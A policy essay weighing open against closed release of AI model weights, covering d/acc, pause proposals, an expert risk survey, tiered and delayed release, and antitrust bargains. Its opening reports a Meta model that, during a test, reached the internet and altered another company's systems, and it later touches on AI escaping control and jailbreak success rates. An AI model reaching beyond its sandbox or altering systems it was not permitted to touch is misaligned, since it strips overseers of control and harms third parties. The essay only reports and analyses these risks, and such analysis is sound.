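Accidents are a danger too. During a test, a Meta model got onto the internet through a testing company's mistake and altered another company's internal systems. Meta plans to publish the weights of a newer model, Muse Spark 1.2. Tech Policy Press argues that the model should face the same tests as a closed one. That seems right, since publishing a model does not make such an accident less likely.

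The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *AI #179 Part 2*, objects to exempting open models from safety laws, because no law can always let anyone publish any open model and also prevent catastrophes. If tests showed that the next open model could guide an amateur through making a pandemic germ, a government bound by a blanket exemption could do nothing to stop its release. This is a good argument for letting governments block some releases, but it doesn't show that they would use that power sparingly.

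### Would fewer holders make the world safer?

Some people think concentrating AI would lower other risks. Nuclear deterrence has held partly because only nine countries have the weapons and each has a lot to lose. If AI let thousands of groups make something as deadly, some of them would not care about retaliation. Defences would have to work against every such weapon, so a few strong governments might need to keep the most capable AI to themselves and stop others from building it.

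A small group of developers could also agree to pause more easily than a large one. If each developer has an independent 95% chance of agreeing, four will all agree 81% of the time, but forty will all agree only 13% of the time.

In *Against SURA*, the blogger Scott Alexander (2026) bases a plan on this. He would prefer a worldwide pause lasting decades. If governments can't agree on one, he wants the leading safety-minded companies to pause together for as long as their joint lead lasts. They would use their most advanced AI during that time to work out how to control superintelligence, then release it just before a less careful company caught up. A six-month lead would allow six months of work, but open models could shorten the lead by keeping careless developers close behind, as in Bostrom's account of racing.

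Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, answered Alexander on 28 November. In *Contra Scott on SURA*, Buterin (2026) describes the plan as a race by "the good guys" to build dangerous AI before anyone else. That is harsh, because Alexander presents the plan as a fallback. But he also says it works best if safety-minded companies are as far ahead as possible, which gives them a reason to hurry.

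Buterin also warns that several companies could adopt the plan at once and treat one another's progress as a threat, according to EconoTimes' *Buterin Says Closed AI Race Could Put Global Power in Few Hands* (2026). That is plausible, since OpenAI's founders had similar fears about Google when they started the company.

Open release might still raise the risk of AI escaping human control. Tse and colleagues found no substantial evidence that it raises this risk more than closed release does, and left the risk out of their list. Their finding doesn't address Alexander's concern about how much time competition leaves for safety work.

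A few people go further and argue that even a single ruler would be tolerable. They reason that if AI made goods extremely cheap, the ruler would need only a little kindness to give everyone a comfortable life. But people who seize absolute power may be less kind than most, and a ruler who feared rebellion might prefer to keep the population weak.

### The case for spreading

Buterin's alternative, defensive acceleration (d/acc), is to speed up technologies that protect people more than they help attackers, and to spread them widely. He proposed this in a 2023 essay, "My techno-optimism", and discussed it with 80,000 Hours. In *A Year in Review of Decentralized Accelerationism and Artificial Intelligence* (2025), he adds that the effort should be decentralised and democratic. If nobody has a decisive advantage, the public does not have to trust any one company's good intentions.

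One example is formal verification, a mathematical proof that a program meets its specification. Writing such proofs is slow, but AI could speed it up. If a program were proven never to reveal a password, an attacker could not get the password by exploiting a mistake in the program's code, however capable the attacker's AI was. The proof would not help if the specification was wrong or an employee gave the password away.

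Defenders are also numerous and often poor. Manhattan Institute's *New Policy Memo* describes a recent warning from American, European and British security agencies about major flaws in PHP, a programming language used by about 70% of websites. PHP's developers quickly released a fix, but website owners still had to install it. The companies most at risk tend to spend too little on security, so cheap AI could help them more than another expensive expert would. They need access to a capable model, but not necessarily to its weights.

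Attackers could still get closed weights, because closed models can be breached too, as the July letter that Microsoft published points out. A thief who copied the only model with a particular hacking ability would have an advantage over everyone except its owner, while defenders could at least study an open model before criminals used it against them.

Governments can also stop attackers at other points. AI Frontiers' *Precaution Shouldn't Keep Open-Source AI Behind the Frontier* proposes relying more on banks to catch fraud, social media companies to moderate content, and sellers of fertiliser and synthetic DNA to control dangerous materials. These checks work whichever model a criminal uses. They are most useful when an attacker needs something that few companies sell, and less useful when the attacker needs only a computer.

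Critics of d/acc reply that Buterin's hopeful precedents, such as acid rain and the hole in the ozone layer, developed slowly enough for people to repair the damage. A pandemic designed with AI might spread too fast for that.

### What 272 experts thought

For *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), Saeri, Graham and colleagues asked 272 AI specialists from 37 countries to rate 24 risks. They used the Delphi method, in which experts answer anonymously, read one another's answers and reasons, and may then revise their own answers. The study ran for three rounds between September and November 2025, and 214 experts completed all three.

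For each risk they knew about, the experts divided 100 points among five levels of harm, from negligible to catastrophic. A catastrophe meant more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in losses, or a comparable political or social harm, such as the collapse of democracy worldwide. They did this twice, first assuming that governments and companies carried on as before, then assuming that they took practical, affordable precautions.

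| | Power centralisation | Weapons and cyberattacks |
|---|---|---|
| Average severity, out of 5 | 3.47 | 3.49 |
| Chance of catastrophe by 2030 if practices don't change | 18.0% | 21.0% |
| 95% confidence interval | 12.1 to 24.8% | 15.1 to 27.5% |
| Chance of catastrophe with precautions | 11% | 12% |
| Experts who put it among their top three concerns | 23.5% | 26.8% |

The confidence intervals overlap too much to tell which danger the experts considered more likely. Fewer than ten people account for the difference in top concerns. Precautions lowered the estimate for weapons and cyberattacks slightly more than the estimate for power centralisation. One expert called power centralisation "perhaps the most stubbornly persistent risk", because the companies that develop AI are well placed to keep its benefits.

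These categories only roughly match the choice between spreading and concentrating AI. "Weapons and cyberattacks" includes autonomous weapons built by governments, which have little to do with open weights. "Power centralisation" includes unequal sharing of benefits, so an expert could expect $100 billion of economic harm from it without expecting a dictatorship.

Saeri and colleagues' scale treats lasting authoritarian rule as equal in severity to one million deaths, but they also acknowledge that it might belong in the same category as more than 100 million deaths. If so, the study understates how bad power centralisation could be.

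Different experts rated different risks, with between 34 and 163 rating each one. Specialists may worry most about their own subject, and people already worried about AI may have been more willing to take part. In other studies, experts have given much higher chances of extreme outcomes than forecasters with good records did. The ratings also came before the restricted releases and the Hugging Face attack of 2026, which could have raised either estimate had they happened earlier.

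### Tiered release

Under tiered release, evaluators test each model and the results determine how widely its developer may share it. *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025), a paper for the Centre for Future Generations, a Brussels think tank, proposes this approach. Developers could publish a model if they showed that its risks were under control. More capable models would face stricter conditions, and only verified users with approved purposes might get the weights of the most dangerous ones.

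Tse and colleagues would also consider how well society can protect itself. For instance, a model that gives some help with biology would be less dangerous if every DNA supplier screened its orders, so it could move to a more open tier as defences improved. They would set the warning thresholds lower for open models, since a developer can't monitor or withdraw them once they are released.

At present, developers mostly decide for themselves whether a model is safe to release openly. In July 2025 OpenAI delayed its open-weight model gpt-oss, trained a copy to behave maliciously and tested that copy. OpenAI concluded that gpt-oss was not substantially more dangerous than existing models and published it. Within weeks, DeepSeek and Alibaba released similarly capable models without presenting comparable tests.

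Moving the decision to government could create a new concentration. ARI (2026), an advocacy group that favours federal AI rules, says the Trump administration regularly prevents frontier releases using criteria it hasn't specified. The FRONTIER Act, a bill in Congress, would make one official, appointed by the commerce secretary, responsible for enforcement. Mowshowitz points out that if this official chose not to enforce the act, nobody else could, because it would permanently override state laws. An official who did enforce it could favour some companies.

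Özcan and colleagues separate the evaluators who set standards from the governments that enforce them, which would make this harder. Publishing the criteria, letting developers appeal to a court, and setting a deadline for the government's decision would also help. After the deadline, a developer could release its model unless the government had given reasons to stop it.

The evaluators also need enough staff. The Institute for Security and Technology warns that a pre-release testing requirement is only as strong as CAISI's capacity to keep up. It suggests that a government team could be faster and more independent than a new industry of private assessors, since there are only about five frontier developers to test.

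### Release after a delay

A developer can also give a model to defenders first and publish its weights once they have had time to prepare. Anthropic's Project Glasswing gave a model to defenders but did not promise to publish the weights.

iProUP's *Vitalik Buterin advierte que la IA ultra regulada podría profundizar la desigualdad* reports that Moonshot deliberately left advanced hacking out of the training data for Kimi 3.1. Buterin supported the decision because it gives people time to check old software and prove that new software is safe. In joint British and American tests, the earlier Kimi K3 had scored 32.2% on exploiting software flaws, while the leading closed American models averaged 76.2%. Defenders therefore still have some time, though others could train an open model further in hacking.

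The right length of a delay depends on how long the repair takes. Programmers can fix some flaws in days, but replacing the world's encryption would take years. In late 2026, US security agencies issued a joint statement on advances in breaking codes and computer systems. Eight technology companies, including Anthropic and OpenAI, joined the government in urging a rapid move to encryption that quantum computers can't break. Mowshowitz (2026) writes in *AI #197* that unexpected advances of this kind could be much more dangerous if closed American models did not have a large lead.

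Delaying a model's release protects people only until someone else publishes an equally capable one. If one company waits a year but a competitor publishes after four months, the last eight months of waiting add no protection. The delay would therefore have to be short unless developers in both the United States and China agreed to it.

Whoever can extend the delay in releasing a model controls access to it. A company that earns money from a closed model has a reason to keep finding risks to study, and a government may want to keep an advantage over its citizens. An automatic end date would limit both. Anyone who wanted more time could be required to publish evidence and persuade a body that neither sells the model nor uses it for security work.

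### Wide access without weights

A developer can offer its best model to everyone through a paid or public service while keeping the weights private. The developer can then watch for misuse, fix faults and withdraw the model in an emergency. According to SmarterX, Thinking Machines Lab, led by former OpenAI technology chief Mira Murati, has proposed starting with monitored access and moving towards full open release as evidence of safety accumulates.

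This would serve most people who need a good answer from a model and don't need to retrain it. But the developer would decide who could use the model and for what. Buterin thinks restricting uses is much less harmful than restricting users. iProUP reports that he fears a society in which people have second- or third-class access to AI depending on their credentials and nationality.

Denying hacking help to everyone would avoid that, but the people who defend hospitals would lose that help too. Some vetting is therefore hard to avoid, though companies are not necessarily the ones who should do it. AI Central's *The “Safety” Cartel* argues that a company that helps set safety thresholds can influence when a competitor's model reaches the market. It cites an analysis suggesting that Glasswing might break the Sherman Act, the main US law against agreements that restrain trade.

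An independent licensing body could approve defenders under one set of rules for all companies. The law could also require developers to serve any customer who met those rules, much as telephone companies must. Buterin has suggested physically splitting a model's weights between countries, so that no organisation holds them all. No country could then use the model on its own to dominate the others, but each might be able to switch it off for everyone.

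### Antitrust protection in return for open models

US AI companies want protection from antitrust law, which limits agreements between competitors, so that they can cooperate on security. Manhattan Institute's *An American Answer to China’s Open AI Models* proposes giving it to companies that commit to publishing capable open-weight models on a predictable schedule, after each model passes an independent risk evaluation. The protection would let them work with rivals on safety and against distillation.

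The company would not have to publish its newest model, but the model it released would need to be better than Chinese alternatives, safe enough to publish, and unlikely to reveal valuable secrets. The Manhattan Institute admits that few models may meet all three conditions. Because open Chinese models are only months behind the frontier, a company would sometimes have to give away a model it had recently been selling.

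The exchange could improve the safety of the open models people use. In a 2025 US government test, DeepSeek's most secure model complied with 94% of openly malicious requests when testers used common tricks, while the American models tested for comparison complied with 8%. Openness alone doesn't explain the difference, because OpenAI's open gpt-oss resisted attempts to hijack it at least as well as any DeepSeek model in the same study. Better safeguards would help businesses that use a model unmodified, but they wouldn't stop people who remove them.

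Antitrust officials doubt that companies need an antitrust exemption. Federal Trade Commission chairman Andrew Ferguson said that regulation combined with an exemption "sure sounds like moat-digging", as quoted in Mondaq's *AI Safety Collaboration And Antitrust*. Jonathan Kanter, former head of the Justice Department's antitrust division, says the law already permits genuine cooperation on safety. If they are right, companies have little reason to publish anything in return for one.

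An exemption would matter most for agreements about how fast to develop AI and when to release it. The government's existing guidance on sharing cyber threats does not clearly cover such agreements. Alexander's joint pause would be one, but so would a cartel's agreement to delay better products to protect profits.

Congress would set the terms, and the evaluators would approve each release. A company that regretted the bargain might try to make its model fail the evaluation, so companies should not choose or pay the evaluators. The evaluators would also need to be independent of the administration, which could otherwise approve only its favourites. Even if that happened, the public would keep the models already published, because nobody could take them back.

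### Where the two sides part

People disagree partly because they have different expectations about whether better AI will help attackers or defenders more when both have it. Buterin is betting about 90% of his wealth that it will help defenders more in cryptocurrency security, according to iProUP. That expectation is reasonable for software, because a program has a limited number of flaws and a fix can protect everyone who installs it. In biology, an attacker needs only one germ that spreads, while defenders have to detect it, develop a vaccine and get it to billions of people. Someone could therefore support open models for programming but want advanced virology kept out of them.

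They also disagree about how long open models will lag behind closed ones. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) puts the lag at 4.4 months and finds that open models are improving faster. If that trend continued, they would catch up within a year. If other developers can soon match a closed model, restricting open weights gives defenders little extra time, but it also gives the closed model's owner little lasting power. If the gap grew to several years, restriction would give defenders much more time and the owner a much more dangerous advantage.

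Finally, restriction is easier to accept if courts, legislators and competitors can control the few who keep the technology. US courts were slow to check the government's ban on Anthropic in 2026 and never ruled on the order against Fable. The experts in Saeri and colleagues' study held AI developers and governments most responsible for preventing harm, but judged users and the public most vulnerable to it. Many of the people who would suffer most from a bad decision about access have no direct say in it.
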